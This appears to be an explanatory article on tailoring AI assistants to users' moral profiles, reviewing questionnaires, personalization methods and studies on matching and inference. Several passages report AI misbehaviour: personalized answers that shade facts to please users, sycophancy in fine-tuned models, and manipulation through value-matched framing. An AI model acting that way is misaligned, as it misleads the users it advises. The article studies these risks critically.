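# Risks and benefits of personalizing AI assistants to a user's inferred moral profile

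## What is a moral profile, and how does an assistant adapt to one?

A moral profile is an estimate, usually a list of scores, of how much weight a person gives to each of several moral concerns, such as preventing harm or standing by one's group. Psychologists have compiled such profiles for decades to study how cultures and political camps differ. AI assistants, the chat programs that run on large language models, can now estimate what a user considers right and wrong and adapt their answers accordingly. This is one form of personalization, which means changing an assistant's answers based on what it knows or infers about the user.

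Moral profiles matter most for advice. Two people may ask the same question, such as whether to put a career ahead of a sick relative, and have good reason to want different answers. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, tried to estimate how often users ask such questions. They sampled 10,000 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and had a language model sort them. Only 92 (under one percent) were requests for personal advice, and 23 of those involved a conflict between important values. That is about one in four, though with so few cases the true share could be anywhere from 17 to 35 percent. The count is probably low because it misses conflicts that surface later in a conversation.

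### Moral foundations

The best-known list of moral concerns comes from moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004 to explain why moral codes differ so much across cultures yet return to the same themes. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Zangari, Greco and colleagues, 2024) breaks the theory into four claims: some moral sensitivities are innate, culture shapes them, moral judgement is mostly quick and automatic, and it draws on several concerns that can conflict. The theory calls these concerns foundations, and the original five are care (shielding others from suffering), fairness (just treatment, and anger at cheats), loyalty to one's group, authority (respect for legitimate rank and tradition) and purity (avoiding bodily or spiritual contamination). Psychologists call care and fairness the individualizing foundations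 because they protect individuals, and the other three the binding foundations because they hold groups together.

The standard instrument is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ-30), which has six items for each of five foundations. In one half, people rate how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is wrong, and in the other they agree or disagree with moral statements. On the self-scoring sheet in *The Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008), each answer counts from 0 to 5, and the respondent adds up the six answers for each foundation. The five totals, each between 0 and 30, are that person's moral profile. Politically moderate Americans average 20.2 for care, 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for purity.

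A Norwegian survey gives clear evidence of how separate the five scores are. The polling firm Kantar gave the questionnaire to a web panel in September 2021, and Enstad and Finseraas (2024) used the answers to validate a Norwegian translation in *Moral Intuitions and Political Orientations among Norwegian Voters*. Andersen and Dichas (2026) report the averages and correlations for the survey's 1,282 respondents in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*. In this survey, each answer is scored from 1 to 6, so totals range from 6 to 36. A correlation of 1 would mean that two scores rise and fall together in a perfectly linear relation, and 0 would mean that they have no linear relation.

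| | Average | r with care | r with fairness | r with loyalty | r with authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 26.7 | | | | |
| Fairness | 27.0 | 0.61 | | | |
| Loyalty | 21.6 | 0.37 | 0.30 | | |
| Authority | 22.0 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.67 | |
| Purity | 20.0 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

The foundations fall into two groups. Care correlates with fairness at 0.61, and the three binding foundations correlate with each other at 0.64 to 0.67. Correlations between the groups are much weaker, but none is negative. A Norwegian who cares a great deal about fairness is no less likely than others to respect authority, so an assistant would be wrong to infer from a user's talk of fairness that the user cares little about authority.

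One person's scores are also rather imprecise. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how well the items of a scale agree with each other, is between 0.62 and 0.72 in this sample. By the usual formula, one person's care score has a margin of error of about five points either way, which is as large as the gap between the average scores for care and loyalty.

Critics of using the theory to measure individuals also say that the five-part structure fits people's answers poorly in many samples, and that in one comparison of 27 societies the scores did not mean the same thing across populations. They also object that the questionnaire items ask for opinions on general principles, which may poorly predict what the person would decide in a real case.

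In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) accept much of the statistical criticism and offer a revised questionnaire, the MFQ-2, which they developed with data from 25 populations. It splits fairness into equality and proportionality, because people who want equal shares for all and people who want reward in proportion to effort both say they want fairness. Its six foundations are care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. One care item is "Caring for people who have suffered is an important virtue", which respondents rate from 1 (does not describe me at all) to 5 (describes me extremely well). If someone answers the six care items with 5, 4, 5, 4, 3 and 4, their care score is the average, 4.2. The same calculation for the other foundations might give equality 2.3, proportionality 3.8, loyalty 3.5, authority 2.7 and purity 1.8. Early results across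 countries look better than those of the MFQ-30, but validation continues. In March 2026, Musa, Müller and Hopp published only the plan for a German version, in *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany*.

### Schwartz values

Much of the work on assistants uses a different list, which goes back to the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose refined theory has 19 basic values. Some are moral, such as caring for those close to you or concern for all people. Most people would not call others moral, such as achievement, pleasure and power over resources, but these compete with moral concerns when someone has to choose. Schwartz arranges the values in a circle, where neighbouring values share a motive and opposite values conflict.

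The Portrait Values Questionnaire measures values with 57 items. Each item describes a person, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much that person is like them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh use the standard scoring, which averages the ratings for each value and then subtracts the respondent's overall average. Someone whose ratings average 4.4 overall, 5.3 for achievement, and 3.0 for tradition would score +0.9 on achievement and −1.4 on tradition.

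This subtraction makes the two kinds of profile hard to compare. A person can score high on every moral foundation at once, but not on every Schwartz value, because Schwartz scores measure priorities relative to each other. A high loyalty score on the MFQ is therefore little help in predicting whether someone would choose loyalty when it conflicts with something else, which is usually what an adviser needs to know.

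### Where the profile comes from

A user may state their moral profile, either by filling in a questionnaire or by telling the assistant something like "honesty comes before everything else." All 959 profiles that Poole and Jahanbakhsh collected were stated by users. The assistant may also infer a profile from conversation. For example, a user who keeps asking what would be fair to the others involved unintentionally gives evidence of how much fairness matters to them. Separate experiments test how accurate such inferences are.

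The remaining way to infer a profile is to guess from group membership, using only an identity cue such as party, religion or age and no opinion from the user. The guess has some basis in group averages, but these are weak evidence about any one user. Atari and colleagues report that American liberals score slightly higher than conservatives on care and fairness, and that conservatives score higher on the binding foundations. Enstad and Finseraas found a similar pattern in Norway, where voters on the left combine high care and fairness with low binding scores and voters on the right weigh the two sets of foundations more equally.

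The source of a profile also affects who can correct its errors. Users who filled in a questionnaire know that a profile exists and can correct it, but users whose assistant inferred one may not know it exists.

### How the profile changes the answer

The simplest way to adapt an assistant to a moral profile is to describe the profile in the prompt, the text the model receives along with the user's question. Poole and Jahanbakhsh tried two versions. One lists all 19 values in bands, from those the person strongly prioritizes to those of much lower priority. The other selects the values relevant to the question, then names at most two to put first and two to put lower. Both versions include an instruction not to name the values in the reply, so a reader could not easily tell that a profile had shaped it.

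A memory profile works the same way. Software condenses past conversations into a short summary of the user and adds it to the model's input in the next conversation. The difference is that a machine wrote the description and may have recorded a passing remark as a settled conviction.

Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on new examples, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Training a separate model for every user would be far too expensive, so Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained one small add-on for each of the 19 values. They used pairs of answers to the same dilemma, one that strongly expresses the value and one that does not, and trained the add-on to make the first more likely. The system then combines the add-ons that suit the user and the question.

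Steering changes a language model's activations while it writes, without changing its weights. The activations are lists of numbers that represent the text so far at each layer of the model. Researchers record the activations for texts that express a value and for texts that do not, then use the difference to compute a direction v. As the model writes, they replace the activations h at certain layers with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the change.

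The routes differ in how precisely they change the intended values. Andersen and Dichas compared prompting with a simple form of steering, and measured the effect on the models' own answers to the Norwegian questionnaire, not on their advice to users. A short description of a person who holds either individualizing or binding concerns shifted three models by 20 to 33 points out of a possible 60, but hardly moved two others. Steering did worse. When they steered Google's Gemma 4 towards loyalty, its loyalty score rose by 5.7 points, but authority rose by 8.4 and purity by 5.9. In two Qwen models, the differences between the foundations nearly disappeared. This was a small preprint that built each steering direction from one pair of sentences and tested only one layer. Poole and Jahanbakhsh used about 137 pairs for each value and did move answers towards the intended values, so the poor results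 probably come from the simple version of the method. Still, the way authority and purity rose with loyalty resembles how the three go together in people.

### A friend who cheats on expenses

Suppose a user finds out that a close friend at work has been claiming small travel expenses for trips she never made, and asks whether to report her. The table gives invented examples of how an assistant might answer under two different profiles.

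| What could change | Profile high in fairness | Profile high in loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Speaks of "false claims" and "colleagues who play by the rules" | Speaks of "your friend" and "a mistake she can still put right" |
| Considerations put first | Honest colleagues bear the cost, and one rule should hold for everyone | Years of trust, and her right to explain herself before anyone else hears of it |
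| Recommendation | Tell her that you are going to report it, then do so | Talk to her in private, urge her to repay the money, and do not report it |
| Statement of fact | Employers often dismiss people for this, and may discipline a witness who kept quiet | Employers rarely act on sums this small, and nobody will ask what you knew |

Changing the wording is ordinary tact, and a friend giving advice would also begin with whatever matters most to the listener. Changing the recommendation is more contentious, because someone else's job and someone else's money depend on it. Changing the statement of fact is a different kind of adaptation, because the employer's likely behavior does not depend on the user's values. The two cells in the bottom row cannot both be true of the same firm.

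Real users don't always fit the table neatly. Fairness and loyalty scores correlate at 0.30 in the Norwegian data, and the profile doesn't settle what to advise a person who scores high on both. It is also unclear how a loyalty score relates to friends. The six loyalty items of the MFQ-2 concern country, community and the members of a sports team, and none mentions a friend. An assistant could as easily interpret a high score as loyalty to the employer, which would favour reporting.

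Poole and Jahanbakhsh give an example in which a value profile changed the model's recommendation as well as its wording. The user in their scenario has won a six-month residency to make a series on street vendors, but helps three older neighbours with their medication and a sister with newborn twins. Without a profile, the model recommended staying at home. With the profile of someone who puts achievement and independence first, it recommended the residency, whichever method of personalization the researchers used. One personalized answer also changed the facts slightly. The user had written that finding cover would be a scramble and that some small but real harms could slip through, but the answer referred to "arrangements in place" to look after the neighbours. This is a single example from a small model, and the researchers had told the model to take a clear side, which makes reversals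 more likely than in ordinary use. But it shows that a profile can change how a model describes the user's situation as well as what it advises.

That leak is close to what researchers call sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or mirror the user where a good answer would not. An answer that suits a loyal user is not sycophantic just because the user likes it, but it is if it plays down the fraud, or the risk to the user, in order to please them.

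Excessive agreement of this kind is one of four risks of adapting to a moral profile, because an assistant that knows what a user values can find a respectable reason for almost anything the user already wants to do. The second risk is stereotyping, in which the assistant assumes a user holds the views typical of their group without evidence about that individual. The third is a moral echo chamber, which may form over a longer period and in which a person mostly meets moral views like their own and learns to discount others. The fourth is manipulation through value-matched framing, which means arguing for a conclusion in terms of the moral concerns the listener already holds. Poole and Jahanbakhsh expect that answers fitted to a person's values will also persuade that person more easily, and they see no way to remove this danger by changing the method itself.

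## What is gained when an assistant adapts to a user's moral values?

An assistant that recommends anything has to rank one concern above another, so even an unadapted assistant is not morally neutral. Researchers who measured how models do this by default mostly found a tilt towards care and fairness. This matters because adapting to a user's morality would be hard to justify if the default were neutral.

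### The moral lean of default models

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) gave 21 models from six companies a survey of 116 vignettes, one-sentence descriptions of someone breaking a moral or social norm. In one, a girl ignores her father's orders and takes the car after her curfew. The survey covers the five original moral foundations plus liberty. The models rated each act from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong), and Kirgis compared their averages with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans from a 2015 study.

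Models and Americans ranked the vignettes in roughly the same order, but the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity more leniently. The gap was widest for loyalty. In moral foundations theory, this is a liberal profile. At almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average than the smaller ones.

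Kirgis calls these results preliminary because they rest on one human sample and a fairly small set of questions. The loyalty gap may also arise simply because developers train models to be honest, and loyalty often conflicts with honesty, as when an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did. All 21 models now have successors, so it is unclear whether the drift with size has continued.

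Models differ in their moral leanings. Andersen and Dichas found that Gemma 4, answering the Norwegian questionnaire without an added persona, scored about six points above the average Norwegian on both care and fairness (on a scale from 6 to 36) and close to the average on the binding foundations. Qwen3-14B also scored above average on care and fairness, but it scored 26.7 on purity, where Norwegians average 20.0. Such questionnaires are unreliable for models, however. Three of the six models in this study failed a simple attention check, and reversing the answer scale roughly halved the measured distance between the two most reliable models and the human average.

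A model's questionnaire score is also weak evidence of how it will advise someone. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) is closer to ordinary use because it compares models' and people's judgements of detailed real-life dilemmas, and the reasons they gave. Where people disagreed strongly, the models failed to capture the range of human judgements, and they relied on a narrower set of values than people did. A user whose view is common but not dominant would therefore tend to hear the majority's answer. Writing in another language may not help. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that training on mostly English text can skew a model towards the values of Western, educated populations, and that this bias may persist in multilingual settings.

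A shared lean matters more if it influences users, and there is some evidence that it can. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) gave one group of participants a model programmed to favour duties and rules, and another group a model programmed to favour the best overall consequences. The first group's average score for rule-based judgement rose from −0.23 to 0.60 and was still 0.37 at a third measurement. The second group's average score for consequence-based judgement rose from −0.24 to 0.60, then fell to 0.44. These shifts are large, since the initial standard deviation within each group was about 0.8. But an ordinary assistant has a weaker lean than these deliberately one-sided models, so it probably influences users less.

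### Moral diversity, autonomy and usefulness

Developers usually train assistants on the pooled preferences of many people, so the assistants answer everyone in the same way. Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, warn that this risks a "monolithic value representation", and they propose modelling the values of individuals instead. Dividing users into groups would still treat everyone in a group as alike.

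Moral diversity does not by itself require personalization, though. A default assistant could respect it by showing every user a wider range of moral considerations. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* tests this remedy with Dynamic Moral Profiling, a prompting technique that encourages the model to consider more values. The technique substantially narrowed the gap between models and people, and it requires no record of any user's morals. But many people who ask for advice want a recommendation, and a list of considerations leaves the weighing to them. If the assistant is going to weigh the considerations, using the user's own priorities is more defensible than using the developer's.

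*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026), a position paper, argues from autonomy that users should define their own values and not have dominant norms imposed on them. It also argues from fairness that pooled training favours English-speaking, Western and educated people, so those whose preferences differ get a worse product. Both arguments are stronger for a stated profile than for an inferred one, because an assistant that silently guesses a user's values and gets them wrong is also imposing values on that user.

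The main number the paper cites is a gain of 15 to 30 percent for personalized models on LaMP, a benchmark with tasks such as predicting how someone would tag a film or word a headline. This is weaker support for adapting to moral values than it looks, because those tasks have right answers in the user's past behaviour and moral dilemmas usually do not.

The argument that personalization makes a model more useful goes back to *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023), which also proposes limits on personalization. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues expect that a personalized model can better predict what the user means, adjust to the user's preferences and knowledge, and represent more diverse values and ideologies. Suppose a woman who thinks she owes her parents daily care asks how to tell them that she has accepted a job abroad. An assistant that assumes adult children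 have no particular duty to their parents will help her write a cheerful announcement, when she probably needs help working out who will look after her parents.

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues write of "perceived or realised" usefulness, and the two can differ because a user can be pleased with advice that serves them badly. This matters for the evidence because experiments so far mostly measure whether an answer matches a profile or whether people like it, not whether it helped.

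### Fitting answers to 152 value profiles

Poole and Jahanbakhsh provide the most direct test of matching. They took 132 pairs of Schwartz values from different parts of the circle and had a language model write about a dozen first-person dilemmas for each pair. After other models checked that both sides of every dilemma were defensible, 1,501 remained. From the 959 people who had filled in the questionnaire, they picked 152 profiles, eight for each of the 19 values, that were as different from each other as possible. Unusual profiles are therefore more common in the test than among real users.

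Before answering, the system picks the values that matter for the question. For each value it calculates

s = u × r

where u is the user's score relative to their own average and r is the value's relevance to the query. A language model sets r to 0, 0.5 or 1. The system then tells the assistant to stress the two values with the highest s.

Take a user who asks whether to leave the family farm, with these invented scores:

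| Value | User's score (u) | Relevance (r) | Product (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | +1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Benevolence | +0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Self-direction | −0.4 | 1 | −0.4 |

Tradition and benevolence rank highest, so the answer stresses what the farm means to the family and how the user's departure would affect them. Self-direction is relevant but has a negative score, so the prompt lists it as a lower priority and the answer gives it less emphasis. If the user's scores for tradition and self-direction were swapped, the answer to the same question would have nearly the opposite emphasis.

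The example also shows a weakness in the selection rule. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh describe a full profile to the model, they label any score between −0.5 and +0.5 as near average. This user's self-direction score of −0.4 is in that range, yet the selection rule makes the model play down self-direction, on a question the user may be asking because they want a life of their own. The rule also uses the same r for every user, although Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that one situation may raise different values for different people.

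A second language model rated how strongly each answer expressed each value, on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between those ratings and the user's profile, using only the values relevant to the scenario. A correlation of 1 would mean that the answer stressed the values in exactly the user's order of priority. A third model rated how well each answer's reasoning supported its recommendation, on a scale from 1 to 5. The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and produced 20,064 answers for each method of personalization.

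| What the model received | Rank correlation with the user's profile | Judged logical quality |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.131 | 3.995 |
| Demographics | 0.133 | 3.953 |
| Full value profile | 0.292 | 3.637 |
| Selected values | 0.372 | 3.811 |
| Selected values and steering | 0.478 | 3.163 |
| Selected values and fine-tuned add-ons | 0.522 | 3.41 |

Telling the model the user's age, gender, party and ethnicity made almost no difference. Two other models showed similar results, with the correlation rising from 0.064 to 0.067 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and falling from 0.096 to 0.083 for Qwen3-8B. Demographics may still carry information about values that the models failed to use. But an assistant that adapts to these identity cues risks stereotyping users for little or no gain in fit.

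Selecting values worked better than supplying the whole profile, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh credit both the selection and the contrast between what to stress and what to play down. Their follow-up test suggests that the contrast accounts for most of the improvement. When they removed the list of lower-priority values from the prompt, the correlation fell from 0.363 to 0.295, about the same as with the full profile. Telling the model which relevant considerations to treat as minor therefore raises the matching score, but a good adviser might want to dwell on those considerations.

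Answers that matched the profile more closely tended to get lower logic scores from the model judge, which gave the best-matching method 3.41 and the base model 3.995. The 52 human raters' scores fell less, from 4.10 to 3.88. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the model judge lowers scores for self-interested values as well as for poor arguments. The smaller drop in the human ratings fits that explanation.

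Fit also varied with the user's values. It was weakest for self-enhancement values such as achievement, dominance and control over resources, probably because models are trained to be cautious and considerate of others. On Qwen3-8B, the correlation between users and the unpersonalized answers was −0.04 for users who put dominance first and 0.17 for those who put concern for all people first. The best method raised these to 0.52 and 0.68. Personalization therefore helped both groups by a similar amount, but a gap remained. Closing it may not be desirable, because some users who rank dominance high will ask for advice that comes at other people's expense, and an assistant may be right to resist such requests by default.

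Human readers noticed much less change than the correlations suggest. Poole and Jahanbakhsh asked 51 people to rate how strongly answers expressed certain values, again from 1 to 6, without knowing which answers were personalized. The selected values scored 0.19 points higher in the personalized answers, and scores for other values hardly changed. The researchers chose to test the selected-values prompt, the weakest of their three main methods, so the stronger ones might have produced a more visible change.

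The main result is also somewhat circular, because the profile is both the instruction to the model and the standard for judging its answer. A high correlation therefore mostly shows that the model followed the instruction. Doing so is necessary, and an achievement for a small model, but nobody asked the 152 people behind the profiles whether the answers would have helped them. Poole and Jahanbakhsh say they were not trying to predict users' choices or to maximize agreement with them.

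### What real users prefer

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked users themselves about personalized assistants. In 2023, 1,500 people had rated chatbot answers and described how they wanted an AI to behave. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, returned to talk with four models side by side without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model. The second received a prompt containing either the user's demographics or a written summary of the user that also drew on past conversations and ratings. The third was fine-tuned on everyone's pooled ratings, and the fourth was fine-tuned to learn each person's own preferences as well. The study tested personalization in general, not personalization to moral profiles, though one of the four conversations was about something that represented the participant's values and another was about a controversial issue.

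| Model | Chosen as best first answer | Rating after the conversation, compared with the ordinary model (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the individual | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Fine-tuned on pooled ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary model | 22.0% | – |
| Personalized by prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Both fine-tuned models were rated higher than the ordinary one, but about three quarters of the gain came from training on pooled data, without tailoring to the individual. Training on each person's own preferences added only 1.5 points. People liked the model with the personalized prompt less than the one given no information about them. The pattern was the same in all four kinds of conversation, so there is no sign that tailoring helps more when people talk about their values.

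This may not contradict Poole and Jahanbakhsh, whose prompts improved the match with users' values, because the two experiments used different information and measured different things. Kirk and colleagues also found that much of the penalty for prompting was due to length. People favoured longer answers, and the prompted answers were the shortest, averaging 262 characters, compared with 306 for the ordinary model and 355 for the fine-tuned ones. The individually fine-tuned model kept an advantage over the ordinary one after an adjustment for length, so tailoring may have some benefit beyond longer replies.

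How much people like a model is an imperfect measure of how much personalization helps them. People valued specificity most, and the fine-tuned models were more specific than the others. But those models were also more sycophantic, and people rewarded that too, so part of the apparent benefit may be flattery.

The same experiment gives a reason to distrust models that stand in for users. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's profile, and rank the person's actual conversations. It recovered the overall order of the four models except for swapping the top two, but it picked the individual's favourite only 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69 percent of the time. Poole and Jahanbakhsh had model judges rate the values in a text, and the correlation between judge and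 human ratings was 0.48. In both cases the averages are more trustworthy than any judgment of one person's answer, which is a problem for a technique meant to suit individuals.

Participants would rather be asked for their preferences than have them inferred, which bears on the argument from autonomy. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated the acceptability of asking at 74.2 and of inferring preferences from things like demographics, chat history or psychological traits at 52.5. Their preferences were also fairly stable. When Kirk and colleagues showed them their own descriptions from 2023, 92 percent agreed that these still applied. A stated profile could therefore remain useful for some time, at least for preferences about how an AI should behave.

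### Trust and good advice

People tend to trust an assistant that agrees with them. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), participants rated models as more trustworthy, competent and satisfying when the models shared their opinions. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), users who saw an overview of an AI's values before writing with it relied on it less the more its social values differed from their own. This trust is a benefit only if the assistant deserves it. Sharing a user's opinion doesn't make a model more competent, so the higher competence ratings point more to a risk than a benefit.

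Over several days, personalization may matter less for trust than getting used to the assistant. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five days. The chatbot had a memory profile of earlier sessions for some participants, a summary of a long intake survey for others, and no personal information for a control group. Changes in how competent, useful and close the chatbot seemed came mainly from repeated use. Personalization did affect how people shared information and responded to advice, and the effects depended on the type of personalization. The study varied personal information in general, not moral profiles.

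*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing what people want from an adviser that knows their values. The experiment varies the recommendation and the reasons for it separately, whereas Poole and Jahanbakhsh change both together. The 121 participants filled in a short Schwartz questionnaire and then read eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. For example, a parent who puts family first might have to choose between a promotion and more time with the children. One adviser recommends the family time because being present is how you care for children. Another also recommends the family time, but for a reason the parent cares less about, that saying no now leaves room for a bigger offer later. The third also appeals to caring for the children but recommends the promotion, because the money will provide for them in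 the long run.

When asked which adviser they would consult, participants most often chose the one that argued from their own values but recommended the opposite of their decision. They chose it 40 percent of the time, about 8 points more than the adviser that matched both their values and their decision, and 10 points more than the one that matched only their decision. Much of the benefit of adaptation may therefore come from giving reasons based on the user's values. An assistant that also changes its recommendation to fit the user's profile may be giving people something they did not ask for.

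Park and colleagues inferred the "matching" decision from questionnaire scores rather than from what participants would have done themselves. Another possible explanation is therefore that some participants picked the adviser that recommended the promotion simply because they would have taken it. If so, the profile was a poor guide to their decision, which is no less of a problem for an assistant that bases its recommendations on one.

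When participants imagined giving the advisers new tasks, their preferences shifted towards the adviser that matched both their reasons and their decision, although none of the three was a consistent favourite. Participants chose no adviser 12 percent of the time when the task was only to consult one, and 38 percent of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf.

Neither Park and colleagues nor Kirk and colleagues tracked how participants' decisions turned out, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh's scenarios involved no real decisions. Yet the user on the family farm needs to know about the outcome. A high score for tradition is a reason to take the loss of the farm seriously, but it doesn't show whether the farm will still be able to pay its debts in five years.

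## How accurately can an assistant infer a person's moral values?

An assistant may infer a user's party or ideology rather than the moral profile itself, and accuracy about party shouldn't be mistaken for accuracy about morals. A model may correctly conclude that a man votes Republican and still be wrong about whether he respects authority more than most people do. Language models guess party fairly well given enough text, but the evidence on inferring moral profiles is older and weaker.

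### Guessing party from what people write

*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B on two American websites. On Debate.org, where people debated set topics, 3,511 users had listed themselves as Democrats or Republicans. Reddit users do not state a party, so the researchers chose about 1,000 people whose comments were well received in a forum for conservatives and about 1,000 from a forum for Democrats, then excluded everything these people had written in those two forums. To check the labels, five people read sample comments and guessed each user's party, and their majority guess matched the label 92 percent of the time.

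The models guessed a user's political party from one text at a time, which contained everything the user had written in a single Debate.org debate or Reddit forum. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, averaged over both parties. For Republicans, this score combines the share of people labelled Republican who are Republican with the share of all Republicans the model identifies. Random guessing scores 0.5 on this task, and a perfect model scores 1.

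| What GPT-4o used | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One text | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| A user's non-political texts, pooled | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| A user's political texts, pooled | 0.750 | 0.829 |

A single text is a poor guide to a person's moral values, but pooling several texts helps because the errors partly cancel out. If a model is right about 62 percent of texts and its errors are independent, a majority vote is right 72 percent of the time with 5 texts and about 88 percent of the time with 23. Debate.org users had written about 6 texts each and Reddit users about 23, which probably explains why pooling helped so much more on Reddit. The real scores are lower than this calculation predicts, presumably because a person's way of writing can cause the same error in many of their texts.

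Weighting guesses by confidence also helps. The models rated their confidence in each guess from 1 to 5. GPT-4o did no better than chance on the texts where it was least confident, but scored above 0.8 where it was most confident. Suppose a model guesses Republican with confidence 1 from a user's comment on recipes and again from one on camping, then guesses Democrat with confidence 5 from a comment on health insurance. A majority vote would label the user a Republican, but a weighted vote would give the Democratic guess five sevenths of the weight. The pooled scores in the table come from a stricter rule, which counts only the texts with the highest confidence. On Debate.org's non-political texts, this rule used just 30 percent of what each user had written.

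Some subjects reveal much more than others. GPT-4o scored 0.742 on Debate.org arguments about religion, almost as high as on politics, and did worse on sport, music, fashion and films. It was more confident about texts containing words like "tax" and "abortion", but also "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift". Democrats and Republicans used "abortion" about equally often, so the model must have drawn on how people used the word as well as the word itself.

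These scores probably overstate what an assistant could learn about an ordinary user, because everyone in the experiment had declared a party or won approval in a partisan forum, and none were independents. In an older experiment on web browsing, *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours* (Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues, 2017), party predictions scored 70 percent among Democrats and Republicans alone, but only 60 percent when the researchers added libertarians and independents, who made up more than a quarter of the sample. Chance on this measure is 50 percent.

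Lee and colleagues used two models from 2024, and newer ones may do better. An assistant with a long memory may also have far more text per person than either website provided. But people mostly ask an assistant to do tasks for them, and a request to fix a spreadsheet, for example, contains much less about politics than an argument with a stranger on Debate.org.

### Guessing the moral profile itself

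Research on moral language began by comparing groups. Sterling and Jost (2018), in *Moral Discourse in the Twitterverse*, collected 11 million tweets from nearly 25,000 Americans. Liberals more often expressed concern about fairness, and conservatives about loyalty, authority and purity.

*Moral concerns are differentially observable in language* (2021) combined questionnaire answers from 2,691 people with 107,798 of their Facebook updates. Kennedy and colleagues found that people's language revealed their moral concerns, though more strongly for some foundations than for others. An earlier conference poster on almost the same number of people, *The Relationship between Moral Concerns and Language* (Kennedy, Atari and colleagues, 2020), reported that people who used more words for virtues tended to score higher on care and purity, and people who used more words for vices tended to score lower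 on authority.

Behaviour other than writing also contains some information about moral values. Kalimeri and colleagues recruited 7,633 Americans who filled in questionnaires on moral foundations and Schwartz values and let the researchers record a month of their web browsing or phone use. The researchers split participants at the median of each score and trained a classifier to tell high scorers from low scorers. The chance that it ranked a randomly chosen high scorer above a randomly chosen low scorer, a measure known as AUROC, was between 58 percent (for fairness) and 67 percent (for purity), and about 60 percent for most Schwartz values. The same method reached 90 percent for gender. The researchers stored only the names of websites, not the pages people read, so a fuller record might have improved the predictions.

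*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) reports more recent results for classifiers trained to predict writers' self-reported traits. For moral values, the average F1 score was 0.640 from 3,641 texts, compared with 0.521 for guessing. For political party, it was 0.664 from a different set of 710 texts, compared with 0.490 for guessing. The improvement over guessing was therefore larger for party, but the comparison is rough because the texts differed.

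Sourati and colleagues mainly wanted to find out what happens when a language model polishes the writing first. The score for moral values then fell to 0.578, and the errors were systematic. After the rewriting, classifiers more often took authors to have strong moral concerns and more often took Republicans for Democrats. A user who has an assistant tidy up their emails may therefore leave a record that makes them look more moralistic and more liberal than they are, and any software that builds a profile from those emails will reproduce the error.

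A further difficulty is that people seldom use moral language. For *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022) chose 12 Reddit forums where they expected moral talk, including one where people ask whether they behaved badly. A random sample would still have contained too few moral comments, so the researchers drew half their sample from the 5 percent of comments that scored highest for moral wording. Two small language models were worse at labelling the moral concerns in these comments than older models that the researchers had trained for the task. Even a correct label for a comment may not show what its author values. For example, a program that counts loyalty words would wrongly infer that someone who writes "loyalty to this company is for fools" values loyalty.

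None of these experiments used conversations with an assistant. A direct test would have an assistant infer a person's moral profile from their chats, then compare it with their questionnaire answers. Poole and Jahanbakhsh found that fewer than one in a hundred opening messages asked for personal advice, which suggests that much of the text would be of little use for inferring moral values.

### What ideology reveals about one person

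Since models predict a person's political party better than their moral values, an assistant might infer the moral profile from the user's politics. How well this works depends on how closely the two are correlated. The standard reference is *Moral foundations and political orientation* (Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis of 89 samples with 226,674 people. Most of the samples whose country was known were American, so *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA* (Castilla-Estévez, 2026) measured the same relationships in 96,851 people from 89 countries plus Hong Kong and Taiwan. Its correlations with conservatism were quite similar: −0.15 for care, −0.24 for fairness, 0.28 for loyalty, 0.39 for authority and 0.36 for purity.

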